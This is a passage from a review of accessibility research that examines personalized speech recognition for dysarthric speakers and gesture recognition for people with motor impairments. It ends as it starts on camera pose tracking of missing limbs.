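Fine-tuning reduced the difference in character error rate between the last group and the first from about 50 points to 29, and the ratio from about 22 to 16. But almost a third of the characters were still wrong for the last group, which is probably far too many for dictation. dys-asr's model had a similar spread across its 124 speakers. Half had a WER below 10%, but 12 had one above 30%, and the highest was 71.5%.

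Some ways of preparing training data exclude the impaired speech that is hardest to recognize. The self-training method of Wang, Zhou and colleagues adds a long recording only if the model already transcribes it almost correctly, so the most difficult recordings are never added. Wagner and colleagues discarded synthetic recordings in which Whisper got 35% or more of the words wrong. This removes failed synthesis, but also any accurate imitation of severe dysarthria.

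In the transducer study, several changes that had no effect on the average result made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers. Checking results separately for the speakers who are hardest to recognize would catch such changes, if the test includes enough of these speakers. The study's panel for choosing between models had 41 people, and many of the gains measured on it were smaller than the uncertainty from having so few speakers.

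## Adapting a recognizer to one speaker

A personalized recognizer only has to work for one person, so it can learn distortions that few other speakers share. The drawback is that this person has to make the training recordings.

For *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (2021), Green, MacDonald and colleagues at Google's Project Euphonia built personalized recognizers for 432 people with impaired speech, each of whom had recorded at least 300 short phrases. The median word error rate was 4.6%, compared with 31% for recognizers developed for typical speech. The personalized recognizers also made fewer errors than expert human listeners, and the most severely affected speakers gained the most. People with noisy recordings or fewer training phrases tended to have higher error rates, even if their impairment was mild.

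Standard recognizers have improved a great deal since 2021, and short phrases are easier to recognize than conversation, so neither median is a good guide to the results a user would get today. But the study is far larger than the newer ones, most of which follow a single person.

### From the first prompt to the first update

Personalization starts with choosing what to record, and this choice can matter a lot. Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, trained a recognizer on 1.4 hours of fairy tales read aloud by a German speaker with dysarthria from a viral brain disease. The recognizer had a WER of 15.8% on other fairy-tale recordings but 38.0% on the speaker's everyday speech. Someone who mainly wants to give commands should therefore record commands. Eckert and Schuppler, in *Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric Child Speaking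 Austrian German*, worked with a child with ataxic dysarthria, the child's family and a speech therapist to choose material that included stories, digits, calculations and free conversation.

The Czech teenager in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* called reading prompts week after week "a drag" and described a sense of futility. The researchers therefore had a language model write dialogues about the speaker's interests. Synthetic voices read both parts, and the speaker repeated one character's lines in the gaps. These sessions averaged 420 words, compared with 230 for reading sessions. They also needed no manual transcription, because the researchers knew which line belonged in each gap.

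It helps to record training speech on the device the person will use. The last round of training for the Czech system used almost six hours of speech streamed from a smartphone. Without that round, the average CER was 66% instead of 51%. The phone's noise suppression probably explains much of the difference, though the round also gave the model more training speech.

Someone then has to check that the transcripts match the recordings. For free conversation, that person must be able to understand the speaker, and only relatives and assistants may be able to.

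The developer next fine-tunes the model, changing all its weights or a small part of them. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how Condado, who has cerebral palsy and dysarthria, adapted Whisper to his own Portuguese speech. He trained on 85% of his recordings and used the other 15% to choose among saved versions of the model. The best version usually came after about ten passes through the training recordings.

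A fair test uses phrases that don't occur in the training data. Lobo wrote 100 test sentences without seeing Condado's training sentences, and Condado checked them for duplicates. He recorded them on a different day from the training sentences, so the recognizer couldn't benefit from shared session conditions.

Once the recognizer is in use, the speaker's corrections can provide more training data. Huber and colleagues built a phone app that lets the speaker edit a wrong transcript and send it back with the audio. The app produced 4,446 recordings, or 8.8 hours of speech.

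Updates matter most for people with progressive diseases, because last year's recordings may no longer resemble their speech. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* warns that a personalized recognizer may become less accurate as a speaker changes, but doesn't test this. Condado made his recordings within a few weeks, so his results can't show whether this happens either. Recording the same test phrases every few months would show whether the error rate has risen.

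### Counting the weights in a low-rank update

Full fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model for each person, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) produces only two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, for each weight matrix $W$ it adapts. The adapted weights are $W+BA$. If $W$ is $d \times k$ and the rank is $r$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, so training adjusts $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$.

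Suppose $W$ has four rows and four columns and the rank is 1. The update could be

$$BA=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0&2\\0&0&0&0\\6&2&0&4\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$W$ has 16 weights, while $B$ and $A$ have 8 in total. But every row of the update is a multiple of the same four numbers, so training can't change the rows independently. A rank of 2 would allow more varied updates, though it would need 16 numbers, as many as $W$ has.

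LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning when the weight matrices are large. *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (Muller, Tóth and Roberts, 2026) applied it to the attention layers of Whisper large-v3, which combine information from different parts of the audio and text. Each matrix in these layers has 1,280 × 1,280 = 1,638,400 weights. With a rank of 16, the update to each matrix needs 16 × (1,280 + 1,280) = 40,960 numbers, or 2.5% as many. The updates for all 384 matrices total 15,728,640 numbers, about 1% of the model's weights. One person's file takes up 63 megabytes, compared with 3.1 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned model.

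$B$ normally starts as all zeros, so at first the recognizer behaves exactly like the original. After training, a developer can permanently add $BA$ to $W$, which makes the adapted model as fast as the original, or keep $BA$ in a separate file so that many users can share one copy of $W$.

### Training on other dysarthric speakers first

A personalized recognizer doesn't have to start from a model of typical speech. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* compared four strategies on the eight TORGO speakers with dysarthria, using Whisper-small and test prompts absent from the training data. In this comparison, training changed only the speech encoder.

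| Training after Whisper's own | Average WER |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Other dysarthric speakers | 49.3% |
| The speaker | 36.5% |
| Other dysarthric speakers, then the speaker (average) | 36.5% |
| Other dysarthric speakers, then the speaker (best) | 32.6% |

The last two rows show the same strategy. For each person, the researchers prepared seven starting models, each validated on a different one of the other speakers, and then personalized all seven. The main result, a fall in WER from 71% to 32%, uses the lowest WER of the seven for each person. A new user wouldn't know in advance which starting model would work best, so 36.5% is a more realistic expectation. By that measure, training on other people first made no difference when the researchers used all the speaker's recordings.

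The extra step seems to help more when there are fewer recordings. With it, 128 recordings from the speaker gave a WER of 36.43%, while 256 recordings without it gave 36.99%. A difference of half a point among eight people is negligible, but getting the same accuracy from half as many recordings would be useful. The saving would be smaller if the 36.43% also came from picking the best starting model.

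Which part of the model was trained had a larger effect. With only the speaker's own recordings, training the encoder gave a WER of 36.5% and training the whole model gave 36.6%, but training only the decoder gave 54.2%. This makes sense because dysarthria changes how speech sounds but leaves the language much the same. With recordings from the other speakers, training the encoder alone gave a lower WER than training the whole model (49.3% against 58.2%), perhaps because the decoder had adapted too closely to a small set of prompts.

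Individual results also varied widely around the averages, with WER ranging from 6.6% to 64.3% after personalization on each speaker's own recordings. The speaker with the lowest rate already had a WER of 7.1% without adaptation, so personalization was hardly worth the effort. Training on other dysarthric speakers raised that speaker's WER to 9.8%.

A recognizer adapted to one person can also be of little use to another. One speaker's WER was 43.3% with his own recognizer and between 64.7% and 84.5% with the other seven speakers' recognizers. Replacing Whisper-small, a fairly weak model, with the larger Whisper-medium lowered the average WER for personalized recognizers from 36.5% to 31.1%.

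### Five speakers in 2026

Several studies in 2026 used newer or larger models, but each followed only one person. The table shows four of these studies. Their error rates aren't comparable because the languages, test material and measures differ.

| Speaker | Speech used for adaptation | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, viral brain disease | 98.6 hours | Fairy tales | 128.4% WER | 9.7% WER |
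| Portuguese, cerebral palsy | 3.4 hours | New sentences | 30.4% WER | 12.4% WER |
| Hungarian, stroke | 33 minutes | New sentences | 49.5% WER | 27.6% WER |
| Czech, spinal injury and tracheostomy | 27 hours | Scripted conversations | 94.4% CER | 43.3% CER |

In the German study, most of the improvement came early. The WER on fairy tales was 15.8% after 1.4 hours, 10.7% after 22.5 hours and 9.7% after 98.6 hours, a total that includes the corrections from the app.

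On the everyday recordings, additional reading seems to have helped much more. WER fell from 38.0% after 1.4 hours to 16.1% after 22.5 hours and 7.8% after all the read speech. But the reference transcripts for this test came from the app, where the speaker edited the output of a personalized recognizer. If the speaker overlooked a mistake, a recognizer that made the same mistake would be scored as correct. The 7.8% is therefore probably too low, and independently written transcripts would make the test more reliable.

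The Portuguese result comes from a cleaner test. Condado needed 765 recordings, made with a webcam microphone in his office. The WER was 12.4%, or about one wrong word in eight, and the CER was only 5.4%, so many of the wrong words were nearly right. He now uses the recognizer in a phone app that repeats what he says in a synthetic voice, with an average delay of 1.85 seconds on a local network. Condado and Lobo report that the recognizer does noticeably worse in noisy places, which the test in a quiet office didn't measure.

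Adaptation was less clearly successful for the Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria, whose WER fell to just over 23%. Zhang and colleagues name spontaneous speech and longer read sentences as the main areas that still need work, and everyday conversation depends heavily on spontaneous speech.

The Czech system shows the same weakness. Its CER was 43.3% for scripted conversations, 44.9% for answers to questions and 63.7% for spontaneous conversation. The researchers also had the scripted lines re-recorded in a typical voice, and another version of the same model transcribed them with a CER of 19.7%. Personalization left a gap of almost 24 points on identical sentences. Part of that gap arises because the live system had to detect when the teenager was speaking, whereas the researchers marked the typical speech by hand.

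The system used Whisper Base, a small model that can respond quickly, so a larger one might do better. On short recordings without video or context, it still made fewer errors than three of the four assistants. The teenager said the system understood "essentially most of the time" but had trouble with the names of rockets.

These studies can't show how many people would get similar results. Huber and colleagues give confidence intervals, but these reflect the uncertainty from a limited number of test sentences, not the variation between speakers. The participants are also unlikely to be typical, because someone who gave up after 50 recordings would probably not become the subject of a paper. One participant recorded more than 90 hours of fairy tales, and another is a researcher who learned to program as a child.

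Single-speaker studies are more useful for comparing methods because the voice and the test sentences stay the same, but a different method might work better for another speaker.

### Low-rank or full fine-tuning?

Two of these studies compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, and both found LoRA less accurate. Huber and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 8 and found an error rate 15–39% higher than with full fine-tuning on the same amount of speech. They suggest that LoRA may lack the capacity to learn speech so different from the original training data.

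To test where the difference comes from, Muller and colleagues took a version of Whisper large-v3 already fine-tuned on Hungarian and varied which parts of it LoRA could change. Feed-forward layers are the parts of the network that process each vector separately.

| What training changed | Numbers trained | File size | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 29.5% | 49.5% |
| Decoder attention, with LoRA | 10.5 million | 42 MB | 24.2% | 44.8% |
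| Encoder attention as well | 15.7 million | 63 MB | 14.1% | 29.5% |
| Feed-forward layers as well | 28.8 million | 115 MB | 12.1% | 27.4% |
| All weights | 1.54 billion | 3,087 MB | 11.4% | 27.6% |

With LoRA on the attention layers alone, the CER was a little over 20% higher than with full fine-tuning, within the range that Huber and colleagues found. Adding the feed-forward layers closed about three quarters of the gap in CER and all of the gap in WER. For this speaker, much of LoRA's disadvantage came from leaving out useful layers. Huber and colleagues may therefore have been too quick to suspect that LoRA lacked capacity, though their speaker's dysarthria might also need larger changes to the model.

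Condado and Lobo chose LoRA without testing full fine-tuning, partly because full fine-tuning tends to overfit, or learn the training recordings too closely, with only a few hours of speech. The Hungarian results don't support this reason, since full fine-tuning had the lowest CER with only 33 minutes. Their other reason, that LoRA needs less memory, is a better one for someone training a model at home.

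Results for AdaLoRA, the LoRA variant from the 2025 challenge, also conflict. According to Muller and colleagues, Wagner and colleagues found it more accurate than both ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning for speakers outside the training data. For the Hungarian speaker, it barely improved on the unadapted model, with a CER of 29.0%. Muller and colleagues think that about 80 steps of training on one person's recordings were too few for AdaLoRA to identify which layers needed the most change. Of the seven low-rank methods they compared, ordinary LoRA and its variant DoRA did best and were practically tied.

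The starting model can matter more than the method. Applying LoRA to the encoder of NVIDIA's Parakeet raised its CER for the Hungarian speaker from 50.6% to 69.1%, even though fully fine-tuned Parakeet models have done very well on English impaired speech. Muller and colleagues did not adjust the settings for Parakeet, so LoRA might still work with it. In an earlier study of the same man, a fully fine-tuned recognizer built only for Hungarian reached a CER of 8.9%, lower than any of the Whisper results. It's therefore worth testing several starting models before comparing small variations of LoRA.

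On Muller and colleagues' hardware, full fine-tuning took 7.6 minutes and LoRA took 6.7. LoRA's smaller files hardly matter for a single user, but a company with 10,000 users would need about 31 terabytes to store fully fine-tuned models, compared with 0.6 terabytes for LoRA files of 63 megabytes each.

### Who does the work?

A person with typical speech can use a recognizer immediately, but someone who needs a personalized one must first spend hours recording their speech, often with a condition that makes speaking tiring. It's reasonable to object that this makes disabled users fix a product that already works for other people.

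Recording the speech can take considerable effort. The speaker in Huber and colleagues' study needed long breaks and said that making the recordings would have been impossible without a tool for doing it at home. The Czech teenager took part in 137 sessions, which at about three a week would take most of a year. Delta, the newspaper of Delft University of Technology, describes a man with dysarthria who traveled from Amsterdam by wheelchair and train to record hours of speech for a recognizer.

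Many people need to record much less than this. In Project Euphonia, 79% of speakers reached a target error rate for home-automation commands with 18–20 minutes of speech, and 63% reached it with only 3–4 minutes. The Hungarian study, which used DoRA, shows how quickly errors fell for one man with severe dysarthria.

| Minutes of speech | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.5% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 27.7% | 47.4% |
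| 5 | 22.5% | 41.6% |
| 10 | 18.9% | 36.9% |
| 15 | 17.2% | 34.4% |
| 30 | 14.2% | 30.0% |

Five minutes of recorded speech achieved 46% of the reduction in character error rate (CER) that 30 minutes did. But after five minutes the recognizer still got four words in ten wrong, so the speaker would have had to keep recording. For people with milder impairments or simple needs, using small amounts of speech is a good answer to the objection that recording is too much work. It is a weaker answer for people with severe dysarthria, who are likely to need more recordings and to find each one harder to make.

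People who only need a few commands may not need a full recognizer. *Latent Phrase Matching for Dysarthric Speech* describes a system that learns from small amounts of speech and compares what the user says with stored examples of phrases. The system doesn't depend on standard pronunciation or on a particular language, but users can't dictate new sentences with it.

Developers can also reduce the work asked of users by first training a shared model on impaired speech. Google's shared model closed 64% of the gap to personalized models, so only people whom the shared model still serves poorly would need to personalize it.

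Federated training lets people benefit from one another's recordings without handing them over. In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, all 16 speakers shared the lower layers of a model, while each had their own version of the upper layers. The server built each person's upper layers from a weighted average of everyone's, giving more weight to people with similar speech:

$$\bar{w}_i=\sum_{j}\left[(1-\beta)\frac{|D_j|}{\sum_m |D_m|}+\beta S_{ij}\right]w_j,\qquad S_{ij}=\frac{e^{c_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{c_{ik}}}$$

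Here $w_j$ contains speaker $j$'s weights, $|D_j|$ is the number of recordings from that speaker, and $c_{ij}$ measures how similar speakers $i$ and $j$ are, with a maximum of 1. For UA-Speech, the researchers set $\beta$ to 0.8, so similarity counted for more than the number of recordings.

Compared with federated training that gave everyone the same model, the best version lowered overall WER from 31.5% to 30.4%, and from 71.5% to 69.0% for people with very low intelligibility. These gains may be small because the "personal" layers can still come mostly from other people. If a speaker has a similarity of 0 with each of the other 15, the speaker's own weights make up only about 15% of the mix ($S_{ii}$). Keeping one part of the model entirely local might work better for unusual voices. Federated training also helps more with privacy than with effort, because each person in the simulation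 still supplied at least 40 minutes of speech.

Open toolkits reduce the technical work. Condado and Lobo describe one from Project Euphonia that includes an app for recording phrases and code for fine-tuning a model. It is meant for developers and by default runs on Google's cloud services. Condado did all his model training on a desktop Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory, so his recordings never left his devices. He and Lobo have published their code and a step-by-step protocol for other people with speech disabilities and their families.

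Building the recognizer himself also let Condado decide what it was for and when it was good enough, an advantage over sending recordings to a company. But not everyone who needs a recognizer wants to build one. Condado and Lobo plan to try the method with other people, and acknowledge that they have yet to show it works for someone without their technical expertise.

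## Touchscreen and motion gestures by people with motor impairments

Recognizers make more errors on shapes drawn by people with upper-body motor impairments, even when the stored examples come from people with similar impairments. In the most detailed study, the best recognizer misrecognized 7% of their gestures but almost none of those drawn by other people. People with impairments also took about twice as long as others to draw a shape on a small screen, but about the same time to make a gesture with the wrist, finger or head.

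### How a template recognizer works

Many touchscreen recognizers compare a drawn shape with stored examples, called templates. The best known are the "\$-family", which began with the \$1, or One Dollar, recognizer. Wobbrock, Wilson and Li introduced it in *Gestures without Libraries, Toolkits or Training* (2007). In a 2024 talk, *Making possible things easy*, they explain that they chose the name because the recognizer needs only about 100 lines of code. \$1 represents a shape as evenly spaced points, which removes differences in drawing speed. To correct for rotation, it turns the shape until the line from its center to its first point lies at 0 degrees. It also corrects for size, and it moves the center to the origin so that the shape's position on the screen doesn't matter. It then chooses the gesture whose template is nearest.

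If $C$ is the drawn shape, $T$ is a template and both have $n$ points, the distance is

$$d(C,T)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert C_i-T_i\rVert$$

so the recognizer measures how far each point is from the corresponding point in the template and adds up the results. It makes an error when a template of the wrong gesture is nearer than every template of the right one. A very untidy heart still counts as a heart if it looks even less like the other gestures.

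### Tremor, extra strokes and inconsistent shapes

Tremor pushes points sideways, which increases their distance from the template. It also lengthens part of the path, which shifts points elsewhere in the gesture. Suppose the template is an L that goes 10 cm down and 10 cm across, with five points 5 cm apart. A user draws the same L, but a fine wobble makes the downward part 15 cm long. The five points are now 6.25 cm apart along the path, so the middle point is 1.7 cm above the corner instead of at it. Two of the other points have moved by 0.8 and 1.3 cm. The total distance has risen from 0 to about 3.8 cm, not counting sideways displacement or the effect of recentering the shape.

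Extra strokes cause trouble for \$1 because it accepts only one stroke and compares points in the order the user drew them. Its successor, \$N, joins several strokes into one path. If a spasm lifts the finger and the user continues from the same place, the path changes little, but if the user starts again from the other end of the line, the points are in a different order. To handle this, \$N stores every possible order and direction of the template's strokes. *Gestures as Point Clouds* (Vatavu, Anthony and Wobbrock, 2012) calculates that an X drawn in two strokes has 8 versions and a square drawn in four has 384.

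Their own recognizer, \$P, ignores the order in which points are drawn. It treats a gesture as a cloud of points and pairs each drawn point with a different template point, looking for a pairing with a small total distance. It can therefore recognize a square whether the user drew it in one stroke or four. With templates from 10 people, \$P recognized more than 99% of gestures by new users in its original test. However, a cloud of points has no direction, so \$P can't distinguish a left swipe from a right swipe.

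Ignoring stroke order doesn't help when the shape varies. If someone's circles are sometimes round and sometimes nearly square, a new circle may be closer to a stored square than to any stored circle. Speed may also affect accuracy, even though spacing the points evenly removes information about speed. Wobbrock and colleagues found in 2007 that recognizers were more accurate on gestures drawn at medium speed than on slow or fast ones.

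### Seventy people and 9,681 gestures

Vatavu and Ungurean (2019), in *Stroke-Gesture Input for People with Motor Impairments*, asked 70 people, half of them with upper-body motor impairments, to draw 16 gestures on a 7-inch tablet. The gestures were swipes in four directions and 12 symbols, such as a heart, a spiral, the letter M and a six-point star. They asked each person to draw every gesture nine times, with any finger and any number of strokes.

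People in the impaired group touched the screen in many ways. Seven used the knuckle of the little finger, several used a thumb while their other fingers held the edge of the tablet, and one had a pen strapped to the palm. An unusual technique didn't necessarily cause difficulty. Five of the seven who used a knuckle completed all 144 gestures, while one man with cerebral palsy who used the tip of his index finger completed 21.5% of them. The other two participants with cerebral palsy completed 88.9% and 99.3%, so diagnosis was also a poor predictor of difficulty.

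| Measure | With impairments | Without impairments |
|---|---|---|
| Swipes completed | 87.1% | 98.4% |
| Symbols completed | 94.3% | 99.9% |
| Time per swipe | 0.9 s | 0.4 s |
| Time per symbol | 3.4 s | 1.7 s |
| Path length of a symbol | 16.5 cm | 17.1 cm |
| Total turning along a symbol's path | 75.6 radians | 30.9 radians |
| Strokes per symbol | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Consistency within one person | 0.63 | 0.83 |
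| Consistency between people | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The overall completion rate, the share of requested gestures that people produced, was 92.5% for the impaired group and 99.6% for the control group. Vatavu and Ungurean attribute the missing gestures to fatigue and to shapes that some people couldn't make. In the impaired group, three of the 35 people account for 267 of the 378 missing gestures, and 18 people missed none.

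Symbols drawn by people with motor impairments had paths about as long as those drawn by people without impairments, but the paths turned more than twice as much, the equivalent of 12 full circles rather than 5. The extra bends must have been small, because large ones would have made the paths longer.

Articulation consistency describes how similarly people draw the same gesture. The study's main result, a drop of about 50%, is for consistency between different people. Consistency across one person's own repetitions fell by only about 24%. Many participants thus drew a symbol in a fairly stable way, but differently from other participants.

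### Recognition accuracy

Vatavu and Ungurean measured accuracy by comparing each drawn symbol with templates from other people, so the test was user-independent. They used templates from between 1 and 30 people, with one template per gesture from each, and repeated the test 100 times with randomly chosen templates. They compared eight recognizers, including the methods behind \$1 and \$P, and \$P+, a revision of \$P.

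Vatavu originally developed the \$P+ gesture recognizer for people with low vision, whose gestures also vary more than usual. In *Improving Gesture Recognition Accuracy on Touch Screens for Users with Low Vision* (Vatavu, 2017), it raised accuracy from 83.8% to 94.7% for 10 people with low vision. It was also the best recognizer for people with motor impairments.

| Recognizer | With impairments | Without impairments | Difference | Ratio of errors |
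|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 83.7% | 95.6% | 11.9 points | 3.7 |
| \$P+ | 89.5% | 99.3% | 9.8 points | 15 |

These figures are averages over all numbers of templates. \$P+ narrows the accuracy gap between the groups by about two percentage points. But it removes nearly all the errors for people without impairments and only about a third for people with them, so the ratio of the two groups' error rates quadruples. \$P+ reached its best accuracy for people with impairments, 93.0%, with templates from 30 people. Vatavu and Ungurean give its best accuracy for people without impairments as 100%.

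Accuracy varied widely around the average. Vatavu and Ungurean also report a trimmed mean for \$P+ of 94.1%, which leaves out roughly the highest and lowest fifths of the results. For the ordinary mean to be as low as 89.5%, the lowest fifth must have averaged between 65% and 71%, which means that \$P+ misrecognized about one in three of those people's gestures.

About two thirds of the impaired group had spinal cord injuries, and only one person had Parkinson's disease. So the results provide good evidence about weak or absent finger movement but very little about tremor.

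### Do the templates need to come from people with impairments?

Most developers would probably collect templates from people without impairments. Vatavu and Ungurean tested this approach in a condition they call mixed training. The table shows the accuracy of \$P+ on gestures by people with impairments.

| Templates per gesture | From people with impairments | From people without |
|---|---|---|
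| 1 | 73.8% | 83.1% |
| 30 | 93.0% | 91.8% |

A simple model can explain why a single template works better when it comes from someone without an impairment. Suppose everybody aims for the same ideal shape but deviates from it at random. If $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ are the average squared deviations of the drawn gesture and the template, and the two are independent, then the average squared distance between them is

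$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C-T\rVert^2=\sigma_C^2+\sigma_T^2$$

The user can't change $\sigma_C^2$, but a tidier template has a smaller $\sigma_T^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is 4 for people with impairments and 1 for others, the average squared distance for a user with an impairment is 8 with a template from someone else with an impairment and 5 with one from someone without.

With 30 templates, only the one closest to the user's gesture determines the result. Varied templates therefore help, because they are more likely to include a heart with the same broken stroke or flattened side as the user's.

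However, the small loss at 30 templates may not be real. The 93.0% average excludes one participant who hadn't produced every symbol, while the 91.8% average includes them. If the averages weight each person equally, an accuracy of about 51% for that participant would account for the entire difference. Averaged over all recognizers and numbers of templates, the two sources were practically equal, at 83.7% and 83.5%.

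Training on impaired speakers removes a large share of speech recognition errors, but in gesture recognition, templates from people with impairments add about one percentage point of accuracy at best, and a gap of 7 points remains. However, template recognizers only store examples, so a model that learns from thousands of gestures might benefit more from recordings of impaired movement.

Templates recorded by the user are more promising. In Vatavu's study of low vision, the average gap in recognition accuracy between people with and without visual impairments was 10.6 points with other people's templates and 5.3 points with their own. With eight of their own examples per gesture, people with low vision reached an average accuracy of 96.0%. Vatavu and Ungurean did not run this test for motor impairments, but they found that each person's gestures were far more consistent with one another than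 with other people's, which suggests that using their own templates would help.

### Is 93% good enough?

Vatavu and Ungurean consider 93.0% accurate enough for practical purposes, but also call it "suboptimal" and want researchers to close the gap. At that accuracy, a user who makes 100 gestures gets about 7 wrong commands. If errors are independent, the user completes a five-gesture task without an error about 70% of the time ($0.93^5$), while a person without an impairment would almost always do so.

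The 93% accuracy figure excludes gestures that people couldn't complete. Out of 100 requested symbols, the impaired group produced about 94, and the recognizer would get about 88 of those right. That is about 12 failures per 100 requests, rather than the 7 implied by the accuracy figure. The control group would have almost none. With a single template from another person with an impairment, the impaired group would have about 30.

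The figure of twelve may understate how well people would do in everyday use. Some people stopped because they were tired, and a person who can't draw 144 gestures in one session may have no trouble drawing ten in a day. But other features of the experiment made the results better than they would be on a phone. Participants could redo a gesture if they noticed a mistake, while a phone might already have acted on it. They also pressed a button to go on to the next gesture, so the tablet never had to detect whether they had finished.

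When a gesture can have several strokes, a phone has to detect when the user has finished. If it waits only briefly after the finger lifts, it may interpret the first stroke of a slow user's X as a complete gesture. An accuracy test on complete gestures can't detect this error. Voice assistants have the same problem with long pauses.

The test also left out swipes, the most common gesture, because several of the recognizers ignore direction. Vatavu and Ungurean seem too optimistic in writing that swipes are "straightforward to recognize" by checking how straight they are. They measured straightness as path length divided by the distance between the endpoints, which is 1 for a perfect line. The average was 1.21 for people with impairments and 1.09 for others, so a recognizer that rejected everything above 1.2 would reject some swipes by people with impairments. Comparing only the start and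 end points might work better.

An accuracy of 93% is probably good enough for shortcuts that are easy to reverse, such as opening an app or skipping a song, but it is too low for sending a message or making a payment without confirmation. Because 93% is an average, no one can tell from it whether the recognizer will work for a particular person.

### Watches, rings and glasses

Vatavu and Ungurean (2022) compared drawn gestures with motion gestures, in which the user moves the part of the body the device is on. They used the same small touchscreen device as a watch, as a ring and on the side of a pair of glasses. Fourteen people with motor impairments and 14 without drew 12 shapes and made six motion gestures with the device in each position. The motion gestures included shaking the wrist, tapping a finger and leaning the head forward.

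| Measure | With impairments | Without impairments |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn gesture, watch | 2.29 s | 1.30 s |
| Drawn gesture, ring | 4.02 s | 1.79 s |
| Drawn gesture, glasses | 3.26 s | 1.59 s |
| Drawn gesture, average | 3.16 s | 1.56 s |
| Motion gesture, average | 1.73 s | 1.72 s |
| Consistency, drawn | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Consistency, motion | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Drawn gestures completed | 80.8% | 100% |
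| Motion gestures completed | 88.9% | 100% |

People with impairments took about twice as long as the control group to draw gestures, as they had on the tablet, and used 33% more strokes. Drawing was slowest on the ring, where the difference between the groups was also largest, probably because users had to draw with the thumb of the same hand. One woman with spastic quadriplegia held the glasses between her thumb and middle finger and drew with her index finger. Her gestures on the glasses averaged 4.58 seconds, almost three times as long as the control group's.

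For motion gestures, the two groups had almost identical times and average accelerations (1.86 and 1.85 m/s²). The participants with impairments averaged 15 years older than the control group, which could explain some of their slower drawing but makes their similar speed in motion gestures more striking. They were somewhat faster with wrist gestures (1.62 seconds against 1.92), so they must have been slightly slower with finger and head gestures for the overall times to match. With only 14 people in each group, these results don't rule out a modest difference.

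The timings also include only gestures that people could make. Two people with injuries high in the neck couldn't move their fingers and made no ring gestures of either kind. Two others couldn't do the wrist movements, and a woman with Parkinson's disease became tired and made fewer than half of the head gestures. She completed every wrist and finger movement but couldn't draw on the watch or the glasses.

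The disparity therefore depends on the movement a gesture requires. Shaking the wrist doesn't require the reach and steady contact that drawing does, but the user must be able to move their wrist, so motion gestures are a good alternative for some people and impossible for others. *AdaptType* (2026), a paper on text entry in virtual reality, notes that people with motor impairments differ considerably in which body parts they use for gestures. One way to accommodate these differences is to let each user choose their own movements.

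Similar speed doesn't guarantee similar recognition. Vatavu and Ungurean calculated the consistency of a gesture $g$ in this study as

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{average distance from } g \text{ to the same gesture}}{\text{average distance from } g \text{ to other gestures}}\right)$$

A value of 0.52 means that repetitions of a gesture are about 48% as far apart as different gestures are. For motion gestures by people with impairments, the figure was 55%. This leaves a recognizer less room for error, though the difference between the groups was smaller than for drawn gestures. Vatavu and Ungurean did not test a recognizer on these data, so the size of any difference in accuracy for motion gestures is unknown. (The paper's introduction puts the loss of consistency for drawn gestures at 36%, but the results in the table amount to 18%.)

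No one seems to have updated the 2019 accuracy figures. Researchers could do so with the gestures that Vatavu and Ungurean released from both studies. In *Gesture-A11Y*, Terenti, Bilius and colleagues (2025) have since published a collection of more than 22,000 records of touch, motion, on-wheelchair and on-body gestures by users with various abilities. But accuracy figures from different papers aren't comparable, according to *Performance Testing of Stroke Gesture Recognizers with Gester* (2025), because researchers have tested recognizers under such different conditions. Running current recognizers on both of Vatavu and Ungurean's datasets with one procedure would show whether the 7-point gap has narrowed since 2019, and whether there is also a gap for motion gestures.

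## Camera tracking of impaired hands, missing limbs and wheelchair users

A camera can recognize gestures without the user having to reach for or draw on a screen. But camera systems usually have to locate the user's joints first, and they often fail when a joint is absent or a wheelchair hides it. Three studies of people who have all their joints but move them differently found no significant difference in tracking accuracy between them and uninjured people, although each study excluded some people with severe impairments.

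### A fixed list of joints

A pose estimator returns the same list of joints for every person. Hand trackers commonly use 21 points, and the standard whole-body list, from the COCO image collection, has 17. The estimator gives each point a position and usually a confidence score. The list has no way to record that an arm ends below the elbow, so the estimator still gives a position for the missing wrist. It could give that wrist a low confidence score, but a low score can also mean that a wrist is hidden behind a table.

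*InclusiveVidPose* (Du, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows three errors by ViTPose, a body tracker trained on COCO. In one image, ViTPose marked part of a prosthetic leg as a natural ankle. In another, of someone with a residual arm, it placed the left wrist on the torso. In the third, of someone whose thighs differed in length, it placed the right knee halfway between the hip and the ankle.

Gesture software treats these guesses as real joints. Suppose an app registers a pinch when the tips of the thumb and index finger are less than 2 cm apart. If the user's index finger ends at the middle joint, the tracker still estimates a position for the missing fingertip. If that position is near the tip of the thumb, the app registers a pinch the user didn't make, and if it is farther away, the app can miss a real attempt.

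The usual measure of tracking accuracy is the mean joint position error. If $\hat{p}_k$ is the predicted position of joint $k$, $p_k$ is its true position and there are $K$ joints, the error is

$$E=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat{p}_k-p_k\rVert$$

The result is an average distance, usually in millimeters, so it can hide a large error in one place. If 20 joints of a hand are each 8 mm off and one fingertip is 50 mm off, the mean is only 10 mm, but the app will probably miss a pinch with that finger.

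The formula also needs a true position for every joint, but an absent fingertip has none. Researchers can either leave absent joints out of the average, which hides the failure, or decide where those joints would have been.

### Missing arms and legs

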